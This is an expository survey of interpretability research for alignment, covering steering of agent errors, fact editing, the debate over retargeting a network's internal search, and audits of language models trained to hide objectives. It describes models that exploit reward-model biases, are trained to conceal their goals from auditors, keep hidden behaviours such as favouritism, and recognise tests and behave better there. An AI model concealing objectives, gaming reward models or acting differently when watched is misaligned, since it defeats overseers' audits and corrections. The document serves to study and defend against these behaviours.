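Sometimes the direction that predicts a behaviour also controls it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B as it used live websites. The prompt listed the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of the model's actions were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that didn't exist.

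A probe could partly predict these inventions before the model wrote anything. Given an invented action and a valid one, it would score the invented one as more likely to be invented 80% of the time. Steering along a probe's direction a little later, as the model began to specify the page element, corrected 85% of the inventions and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Out of 1,000 actions, that would leave about 49 of the original 326 inventions and add 47 new ones, reducing the total by about 70%.

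The same steering lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list of actions from one text format to another. The direction had apparently encoded the format as well as the tendency to invent. Adjusting the individual components that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9% of inventions. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that their tools let them detect this failure and steer the model away from it, but not explain how it comes about.

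A probe like this could trigger a warning or a second attempt without steering the agent, because that only requires it to predict the behaviour. But a change of format would make its warnings less reliable too.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers found the same gap earlier, when they tried to edit facts stored in language models. It seemed obvious that they should find where a model stores a fact and edit it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could state correctly.

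To locate a fact, the researchers used a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned a high probability to "Seattle" as the next word. Adding random noise to its representation of "Space Needle" sharply lowered that probability. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time, and identified the layers that brought "Seattle" back as the ones that carry the fact. To edit a fact, they changed the weights in one layer so that the model gave a false answer they chose.

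The edits worked well, but their success had little to do with where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked better in some layers than in others, whether or not those layers carried the fact. In layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there. Knowing a fact's location was hardly more helpful when the aim was to erase or strengthen the fact.

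Hase and colleagues suggest that each layer adds information to what earlier layers have produced, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information travels but does not establish where to intervene. Their experiments covered only simple facts in two fairly small models.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a model and found that edits at random places could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence, on its own, that the model stores the behaviour at the edited place. This is why comparisons with other places and other edits, such as the random patterns in the Sokoban experiments, matter.

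Later work has been more encouraging about locating facts before editing them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which components to retrain when removing or changing facts. Targeting the components that look facts up gave the best results. The changes held up better when the researchers rephrased the questions, the old facts were harder to relearn, and there were fewer side effects. Location can therefore help, provided that researchers identify the mechanism that retrieves a fact and not just the places the fact passes through.

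It may also depend on what they want to change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that locating components works best for factual knowledge, which depends mainly on the parts of a network that process each token separately. These parts tend to keep their roles during further training. Skills such as continuing a repeated pattern depend more on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The components involved in these skills can change during training, so a location found beforehand may be out of date by the end. None of these studies edited a goal, so it remains unclear whether the components behind a goal would keep their roles, as they tend to for facts, or change, as they can for skills.

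## Giving an internal search a new goal

People could change a system's goal without rebuilding its skills if the system kept the two apart. A satellite navigation device does this. Its maps and its method of finding routes stay the same when the driver types in a new destination. The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested in 2022 that a powerful trained network might contain something similar, and that people could align it by changing the destination. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

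1. Find the concept inside the system that corresponds to what people want it to aim at.
2. Find the system's general-purpose search, a process that accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for reaching it.
3. Rewire the search, or overwrite its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The new goal might be human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility, which roughly means willingness to accept correction. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values". He expects the first step to involve building a target from those concepts rather than finding one ready-made. People would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search is still forming, so that the system doesn't become misaligned before they retarget it.

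The plan assumes that training produces a retargetable search, which Wentworth takes from Hubinger and colleagues' argument about learned optimisers. It also assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which implies that the system will have concepts close enough to human ones to serve as targets. If both assumptions hold, he claims, the plan completely removes the inner alignment problem, because people set the internal objective directly instead of hoping that training produces the right one. It doesn't solve the outer problem of choosing the target, so he doesn't consider it robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

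"Completely" is too strong even on his assumptions. Giving a network's search a new goal would help only as far as the search determines the network's behavior. The chess network Leela, for example, sometimes works out a winning line and then plays a different move.

### Whether search is too expensive

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised two objections in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The first is that the plan gains nothing from weak tools. He compares it with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Even if the tools can only show which neurons are active, a debater can point out that its opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens, whereas retargeting can't begin until somebody has found both the search and the concept.

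His other objection is that search takes too much computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the problem-solving happens when it chooses which plans to consider, and changing the goal used in the final comparison may not affect that choice. For example, a robot might generate a million plans for removing dust. If somebody changes its final test to "make dinner", it will pick whichever dust-removal plan comes closest to making dinner.

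Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing a brute-force search through a list of complete plans, which good search algorithms don't do. His example was A*, a standard method for finding routes. For each square it could visit next, A* adds the steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it examines the square with the lowest total first. Shah thought A* supported his own view, because anyone who changes the goal must also change the estimates.

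A small example shows what he meant. Take an open 5 by 5 grid, with squares numbered by column and row, and a search that starts in the middle, at (3,3). Its goal is (5,5), and it has a stored table of every square's distance from (5,5). Somebody now moves the goal to (1,5) but leaves the table alone. The totals are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
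| Row 5 | 8 (new goal) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 (old goal) |
| Row 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 (start) | 4 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Row 1 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The search first examines the nine squares that total 4, which are the ones between the start and the old goal. It must then examine the six squares that total 6 before it can pick the new goal, which is only four steps from the start. Recomputing the table for (1,5) lowers the new goal's total to 4. The search then examines just four squares before reaching it, provided that it breaks ties in favour of the square with the smaller estimate.

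On 25 squares the wasted work is trivial, but in a very large space a search that checks the wrong places first may never reach the right one. The old table can also make the search return a route that is longer than necessary, because A* guarantees the shortest route only if its estimates are never too high. The old table estimates that the new goal is four steps from itself, when the true distance is zero.

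Wentworth answers that a system can generate its estimates automatically by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, the easier version ignores the walls. The distance from any square is then the number of columns plus the number of rows between it and the goal, which works for every goal. He also argues that shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is useful for most journeys by road, whatever the destination.

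A network that calculates its shortcuts from its current goal would adapt to a new goal, but one that has stored shortcuts for a single goal would not. Shah expected networks to store their shortcuts, because training a system with only one goal would presumably fill it with shortcuts for that goal.

### Retargeting only the outermost call

Wentworth replied that even a system with one final goal has to solve many smaller problems on the way. A robot that has to clean a house must reach the cupboard, open it and find a socket. A search that can take any of these as its goal is more useful than one that can only take "clean the house", which is a reason to expect training to produce a retargetable search that calls itself repeatedly.

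Wentworth would change only the outermost call, the one that sets the overall task, and leave the search free to set its own subgoals. If every call were rewired to aim at the new final goal, the robot could no longer plan for subgoals such as opening a cupboard.

Shah accepted that a trained network could be built this way, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it were. But he expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to their training tasks, with search playing only a minor role.

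Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget an adult human. Shah doubted it, even with complete knowledge of the brain and the power to edit it. Wentworth thought it possible, though the result would pursue a single aim and be very unlike a normal human. As evidence, he listed jobs a colleague had managed over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The list is good evidence that people can plan for almost any goal somebody gives them. But the colleague took on these jobs for his own reasons and could presumably have refused one he found repugnant. The jobs therefore look like inner calls, while Wentworth's plan requires changing the outermost one.

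### Knowledge that serves only one goal

Another commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish combines a search, which people could in principle use for any goal, with specialised knowledge about winning. Suppose somebody wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead. (The commenter wrote of maximising the most pawns a player ever has, which is a slip, since every player starts with all eight.) Its rules of thumb for picking promising moves would mislead the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless because they record who wins, not how many pawns survive. Someone would have to compute new tables, and finding new rules of thumb would probably take separate training.

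The commenter expects such knowledge to multiply a system's speed rather than add a little to it, and gives sorting as an example. Sorting ten items by random shuffling takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort, a standard method, takes about 25 comparisons. A system retargeted at human values would therefore start without most of what made it effective, and might lose out to unmodified systems that kept their specialised knowledge.

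A third participant answered that the systems people worry about most are the ones that generalise well, and that a retargeted system could do enough good even if it were less efficient. That would work if developers retargeted nearly all the powerful systems, but the commenter's worry about competition would still apply if only cautious developers did so.

Another participant in the discussion suggested a way around this difficulty. If people can find a search and identify its target, they can restart training with different settings and check again until the search has the right target. Training would then build the specialised knowledge around that target. This takes more compute than an edit, but the search may settle on a target well before training ends, so each attempt could stop early.

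### What experiments show about retargetable search

Testing for an internal search is hard without a precise definition of one. *Searching for Search* (2022) adds that researchers have little idea which algorithms networks tend to learn.

The Sokoban network is the best example of a learned search so far. Bush and colleagues found that when its plan sends two boxes to the same target, the network redirects one to another target, which suggests that it represents a target as filled once a box is on it. But *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* considers retargeting infeasible in Sokoban. One might move a target within the network's plan, but every level has the same aim, so the game gives the network no other kind of goal.

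That researcher chose Craftax to test Wentworth's idea because its many long tasks seemed likely to encourage a search that could serve different goals. The agent's goal-specific reflexes were closer to what Shah predicted. The researcher suggests that agents built on language models might differ, since they may have learned from their training text about any goal people would want to give them.

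Language-model agents already accept new goals in their prompts, so their behaviour can largely be retargeted. That doesn't show that they contain a search with a single place for the goal. An internal edit would matter most where a system failed to adopt the goal in its prompt, or only appeared to adopt it. Nobody has demonstrated a successful edit in such a case.

Retargeting is much easier when people build the search themselves. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) studies planners that use a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. The planner scores the predicted results by their distance from a goal, and anyone can change the goal without changing the network. But the paper proves that this scoring can make a planner stop moving even when its predictions are perfect. For example, a robot may have to go round a table to reach a door directly behind the table. Standing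 still scores best if every available step takes the robot further from the door.

The remedy was to have planners aim at a nearby state taken from recorded experience. They then reached goals they otherwise missed, without any change to the models. Extra search towards the final goal didn't bring the same gains. These results partly support both sides of the 2022 debate. A search can serve many goals, as Wentworth supposed, but the right final goal is not always enough to guide it, as Shah worried.

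The evidence only partly supports the assumption that trained systems contain a search process that can be retargeted. Some trained networks search, and some planners can be given new goals, but the planners that are easiest to retarget are those designed for it. No experiment has yet given an arbitrary new goal to a search process that emerged in training.

### Whether the system has the right concept

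*Natural Abstraction* sets out the two claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The first is that a small amount of information about a system usually captures everything relevant to things far away from it. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries, which are people's ordinary concepts.

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that any uncertainty about their positions and speeds soon grows until those details no longer help predict what the gas will do. An observer can then predict the gas only from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This is true for a physicist, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to use the same three quantities.

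*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions for this kind of agreement. A natural latent is a quantity that accounts for all the connections between the parts of a system and that an observer can work out from different parts separately. For example, if an observer knows that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first 500 tosses don't help predict the next 500. Either batch alone is enough to estimate that figure to within about four percentage points, so two people who saw different batches would arrive at nearly the same estimate. The paper proves that one observer is guaranteed to be able to translate such a concept into another's terms if and only if its conditions hold, though the observers still have to find out which concepts match.

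What people want may not be a natural concept in the way that the bias of a coin is. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, and may not be natural for a system with a different design. At the end of 2025, Wentworth still planned to retarget the search and still regarded natural abstraction as the main bottleneck. He called natural latents a foothold, and said it was wide open how networks come to represent the structure of the world.

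*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines a 2024 hypothesis that networks represent different kinds of data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, perhaps because they are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, they might converge on human concepts too. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't establish shared concepts, since the similarity may reflect a spurious correlation.

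*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a good reason for that caution. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using a standard similarity score from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612 with one another, but models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. The similarity between trained models was also concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the models settle on an answer, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Agreement about what the input contains helps with retargeting but is not enough, because the search would use the concept to judge plans.

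*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that natural selection could never have aimed humans directly at genetic fitness, because until recently they had no concept of it. Language models have an advantage here, because AI systems will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness much earlier in their development. A system can have a concept without caring about it, but Wentworth's third step is meant to connect the concept to the system's goals.

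The concept may also be too vague. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that systems learn a concept only as precisely as their training requires. For example, a system trained to draft emails might learn a concept of what its user wants that works well for emails but badly for running a company. Another commenter on Wentworth's original post raised the related problem that an inventive system will think of plans that take it outside the situations where the concept has a clear meaning. Researchers would therefore need to know both that a network has a concept of what people want and how that concept applies to plans nobody has tried.

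### Detecting an objective without replacing it

A more modest aim is to read a system's objective without changing it. In *High-level interpretability* (2023), Colognese and Jose define an internal objective as the criterion a system uses to select actions that lead to its target outcome. In a thermostat, it is the stored temperature. This definition doesn't require the system to run a search, so the approach could work on the kind of system Shah expects.

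An overseer who could detect a system's objective could stop the system before it did harm, or use what they found to correct its training. Detecting the objective might be useful even if nobody could interpret it. If a system has behaved well for months and the information guiding its actions suddenly changes, the overseer could shut it down and investigate. This only works if the system's objective was good to begin with.

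Colognese and Jose tried a simple version on the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. They reasoned that a mouse seeking cheese must use the cheese's position to choose its route, so a probe should be able to read that position in the network's middle and later layers. On 1,500 maze images, they compared a network that reliably seeks cheese with one that seeks the top-right corner and one with random weights. As predicted, the cheese's position was easiest to read in the cheese-seeking network. When they added a red gem to the mazes, that network's later layers carried little more information about the gem than the random network's did. An overseer who knew that the mouse was seeking either the cheese or the gem could have used the probes to tell which.

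The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy test. The overseer needed a list of possible objectives, and the method can't distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it, because both require tracking the cheese's position. It also couldn't detect the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because all three networks tracked the corner's position. It would therefore have missed the original misgeneralising mouse's goal, although a low score for the cheese would have suggested that the mouse wasn't seeking it.

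A commenter also corrected their interpretation of the probes, pointing out that a probe's score measures only how easily the probe can extract information about the cheese from the activations. They had treated the score as a measure of how much of this information the activations contain. But the picture of the maze always contains at least as much, because the network computes its activations from the picture.

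*Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) proposes an even simpler method for language models, flagging signs of traits such as deceit and discarding the flagged text. Signs that the model is playing a supervillain are no cause for concern while it writes a comic, but if they appear while it helps plan a disarmament conference, the system discards the text and starts again.

Such a detector can still work with many false alarms, but not with many misses. Suppose 100 of a million texts are bad, and the detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Nearly all of its roughly 50,000 warnings would be false, but only about one text in twenty would have to be written again, and only one bad text would get through. This assumes someone can tell when a warning matters. According to the post, if a person has to check each warning, the model can't be used for work that has to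 be done more cheaply or quickly than a human could do it.

### Who chooses the goal, and for what

Even if retargeting worked perfectly, somebody would still have to choose the target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, warn that, given humanity's poor moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They add that evolution may have shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them, and that it isn't obvious what to use instead.

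The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than the true moral theory. This is more practical, but it doesn't fully answer Dale and Saad, since people might agree on a value that evolution gave all of them for bad reasons. Wentworth's preference for a target that fails gracefully partly addresses both problems. A system aimed at accepting correction would let people change their minds about values later, but it would also do whatever the people correcting it wanted.

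A dictator or a criminal could also use this control for their own ends. In the discussion under *High-level interpretability*, one participant concedes that ideal detection of objectives would let an overseer instil any objective. The answer proposed there is for governments to limit which objectives developers may give their systems. To enforce the limits, governments would need access to the results of the detection methods. This would restrain a reckless company, but not a government that wanted to misuse the systems itself.

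The ability to read a system's objective is less dangerous to share than the ability to rewrite it. Several independent inspectors could check the objective without being able to change it, which makes detection easier to govern than retargeting.

The same knowledge can also make systems more capable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, openly promotes it for both purposes. Its *Intentional Design* predicts that understanding what happens during training will let developers teach models from fewer examples as well as align them. Goodfire is forecasting the success of its own methods, but steering has already improved agents' scores at shopping and navigation. The planners in *Aim Short to Reach Far* also reached more goals simply because researchers aimed them better.

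One reply is that the danger depends on what people can do with the knowledge. Understanding a network's reasoning better without being able to correct it mostly helps people who want a stronger system, while understanding that comes with a reliable way to redirect the system also helps people who want to stop it doing harm. Retargeting would provide such a way if it worked, but a developer could just as easily use it to give an expensive system new tasks without ever checking whether its original goal was right.

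## Auditing language models for objectives they do not admit

A developer can ask a language model whether it has an unintended objective, but a model that has one may not answer honestly. In an alignment audit, investigators try to find out by other means. To test whether audits work, researchers need a model whose hidden objective somebody already knows, so they can check the auditors' answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers made such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku and gave it to four teams to investigate.

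### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that learns to imitate people's judgements of responses and then scores the chatbot's output. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot may learn to exploit them, which is a form of reward hacking. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette.

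The researchers first trained the model on documents that presented all 52 biases as facts about reward models. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five as a test. The biases have in common only that reward models supposedly like the results, so a model that had learned 47 separate habits would have had little reason to exploit the other five. The model did exploit them, along with new biases that the researchers described to it only during testing. The researchers concluded that it had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

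The five held-out biases serve the same purpose as moving the cheese in the maze experiments. They also make the model an unusually good test case for auditors, because they gave the researchers evidence of the objective itself and not just of odd habits.

At first the model readily admitted that its goal was a high score. The researchers therefore trained it never to give the real reason for its behaviour. Part of this training taught it that reward models penalise such admissions, so hiding the objective became another way to pursue it.

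### What the four teams found

The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what it was or how it had been trained. After the teams had done an open-ended investigation, the researchers showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its underlying cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams answered correctly. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

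Auditors who talked with the model found many quirks, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but no explanation for them. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue it. When the beginning looked like private notes, the model sometimes continued with a reminder to itself not to mention reward models.

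The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. With these documents, a team could read the biases listed there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The fastest team used one researcher and took 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", checked which sparse-autoencoder features activated, and found one that also responded strongly to training documents about reward-model biases.

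This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed, because an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, found the same documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents discuss AI systems misbehaving, so the features may have added little information beyond the text itself.

The features were more useful when the auditor started from an odd behaviour. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette returns other recipes. But some features for reward-model biases were active while the model wrote a chocolate omelette recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they partly caused the model to add the chocolate. A text search cannot provide such causal evidence. Anthropic still concluded that the study did not establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

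With only four teams, the comparison between them is weak evidence for any particular tool. The exercise was also made easier for the auditors, both because they knew there was a problem to find and because a few documents explained all of it. A real unintended objective may have no written explanation in the training data.

### Repeating the experiment on an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They trained it on the same documents about biases, then on pairs of better and worse responses. They again held back five biases, and the model learned to exploit those too. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well to the held-back biases. Two models could therefore show much the same trained behaviours even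 though only one had much of a general objective.

The researchers then trained the model to hide its objective. They had Claude devise ways to get the model to admit it, and used the successful attempts to train the model to prefer evasive replies. Afterwards, the model almost never admitted its objective, even when the questioner already knew about the biases or could write the start of the model's answer.

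Two subtler techniques also failed on the Llama model. In one, the auditor asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, hoping that it has learned to keep secrets only as the assistant. In the other, the model completes a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely. On the original Claude model, these techniques revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Even the 1.2% rate is useful if the auditor can take many samples, since 100 samples give about a 70% chance of at least one revealing answer. On the Llama model, both rates fell to nearly zero.

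Sheshadri and colleagues examined the altered model with a standard sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. The autoencoder's training had not included the altered model's activations or the documents about biases, but one of its 20 most active features still responded just where the model was exploiting a bias, for example when it added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The same feature was active on the documents describing the biases. This suggests that these seemingly unrelated behaviours share a mechanism.

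But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have labelled it "chemistry" and moved on. The researchers did not run another auditing game, so they could not say whether an auditor would have discovered the objective from the feature.

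### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single test model cannot show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 for *AuditBench*, again from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Not all of these behaviours are goals in a strong sense, but an auditor looking for a goal would have to start from this kind of evidence.

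For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models on conversations that demonstrate it and two on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained one model in each pair to hide the behaviour by imitating evasive replies, and put the other through a tougher procedure that also penalised confessions. Before this secrecy training, the confession rate on test prompts was about 9% for the models trained on conversations and about 51% for those trained on documents. The tougher procedure reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

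The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The auditor investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
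|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to complete, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| The target writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three tools, without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

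All the tools in the top three rows are black-box methods, which use only the target's inputs and outputs. They worked because the helper model did the tedious work of writing a wide range of prompts and returning all the answers at once. The same techniques without a helper were no better than plain chat.

The leading tool, text completion with a helper, was also better suited to half of the targets, the models trained on documents about their own behaviour. Such models often reproduce the documents' content when given raw text to continue. On these models, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder secrecy training and 82.6% after the tougher one. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations.

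### Where access to internals helped

The auditor also tried five white-box tools, which read or change the target's activations. Two steered the target, one towards honesty and the other towards the state it is in when somebody has written the start of a confession for it. A third supplied sparse-autoencoder features. The fourth, the logit lens, translates activations partway through the network into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary English.

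These five tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on the models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on models with the tougher secrecy training. Over the whole benchmark, the five tools together did about as well as chat alone. Steering towards honesty lowered their average, and the other four must have averaged roughly 39%.

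One likely reason is that training on documents leaves unusually clear traces. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that simple interpretability techniques could recover what some of these models had been trained on. An internal tool has more to find in such a model than in a harder target, where it mostly returns results unrelated to the hidden behaviour that waste the auditor's time.

Another reason is that the features, the logit lens and the oracles all used activations from 50 general questions about the model. A behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic may leave no sign in those activations, and none of the white-box tools helped to find it. However, when the target had to write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of them. The auditor then tested how the target treated such users, and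 identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

The features were much more helpful with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the auditor discovered this scepticism in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in eight runs. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But two of the black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15, so access to the model's internals was useful here but not necessary.

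A developer auditing its own model can also compare it with an earlier version. Minder and colleagues had a language-model agent examine how activations changed during further training, and the agent inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only use prompts. Such comparisons may not require access to the models' internals either. Kempf and colleagues reported in 2026 that simple methods based on language models were competitive at finding the differences between two models.

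### Why good evidence did not always help

Before running full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the auditor's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The auditor sometimes barely used its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would have produced anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

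In other runs the tool misled the auditor. Petri tests a model in many invented scenarios, and the default ones mostly offer opportunities for sabotage, which few of these models had learned to take. Auditors who read its reports questioned the target only about a third as often as those without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Compared with plain chat, the reports raised the number of runs in which auditors identified a model that defers to mistaken users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for a model with strong views on animal welfare. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem by making them admit to faults they did not have.

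The auditor could also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for cheating. Petri's reports plainly described another model's growing enthusiasm, and the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. Checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of it, and this was just as true when the evidence came from ordinary conversations.

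Some of this gap may be temporary, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. They also found the raw output of their internal tools too long and noisy to use until they had filtered it several times, so the white-box results depend partly on how good that filtering was.

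### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds nothing. If the audit would have found such an objective 58% of the time, and never reports one that isn't there, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

The tools had an average success rate of 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and then given the tougher secrecy training. If an audit with that success rate found no hidden objective, the probability that the model has one would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

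Even these figures are optimistic, because *AuditBench* doesn't measure how often auditors report faults that aren't there. Every model it tests has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor always submits ten guesses. An auditor who named ten faults in every model would not help a developer decide what to release. The hidden behaviours also come from narrow, deliberate training, and an objective that emerged gradually throughout training might be harder to find. *AuditBench* is better suited to comparing tools than to estimating how often an audit of a real product would succeed.

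### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on capabilities and safety tests, with each new Claude model. The company's most comprehensive alignment test measures how the model behaves in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) announced the best scores yet on this test but acknowledged that the company's alignment testing still had limits.

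One such limit is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, it may not behave well in ordinary use.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. This count can mislead, because a model may notice a test without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 often distinguished tests from real use even when it did not mention the difference. The model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did, but this did not mean that it had become less aware.

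Researchers with access to a model's activations can run a more direct experiment. They find the activations that represent being in a test, suppress them, and run the same scenarios again. If the model behaves worse, some of its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. In 2025, Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to be aware of evaluations, and steered it to act as it would in normal use. When Anthropic suppressed such representations in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its representations of being tested.

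This is one of the clearest uses of internal evidence on a model that people rely on. The experiment requires only a usable representation of one concept, so developers can use it to check how far to trust their other tests without first finding the model's goals. Suppressing activations may disturb more than the intended concept, however, so researchers need to compare the edit with random ones, as in the Sokoban experiments. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the edit may have missed the relevant activations.

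Later system cards show that the problem persists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that internal evidence indicates Mythos 5 recognises some of its own actions as transgressive, and that it too does not always say when it suspects a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. The measures do not always agree. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion than Opus 4.7 on one measure, while results from Petri indicated the opposite, and that Anthropic trusted the first measure.

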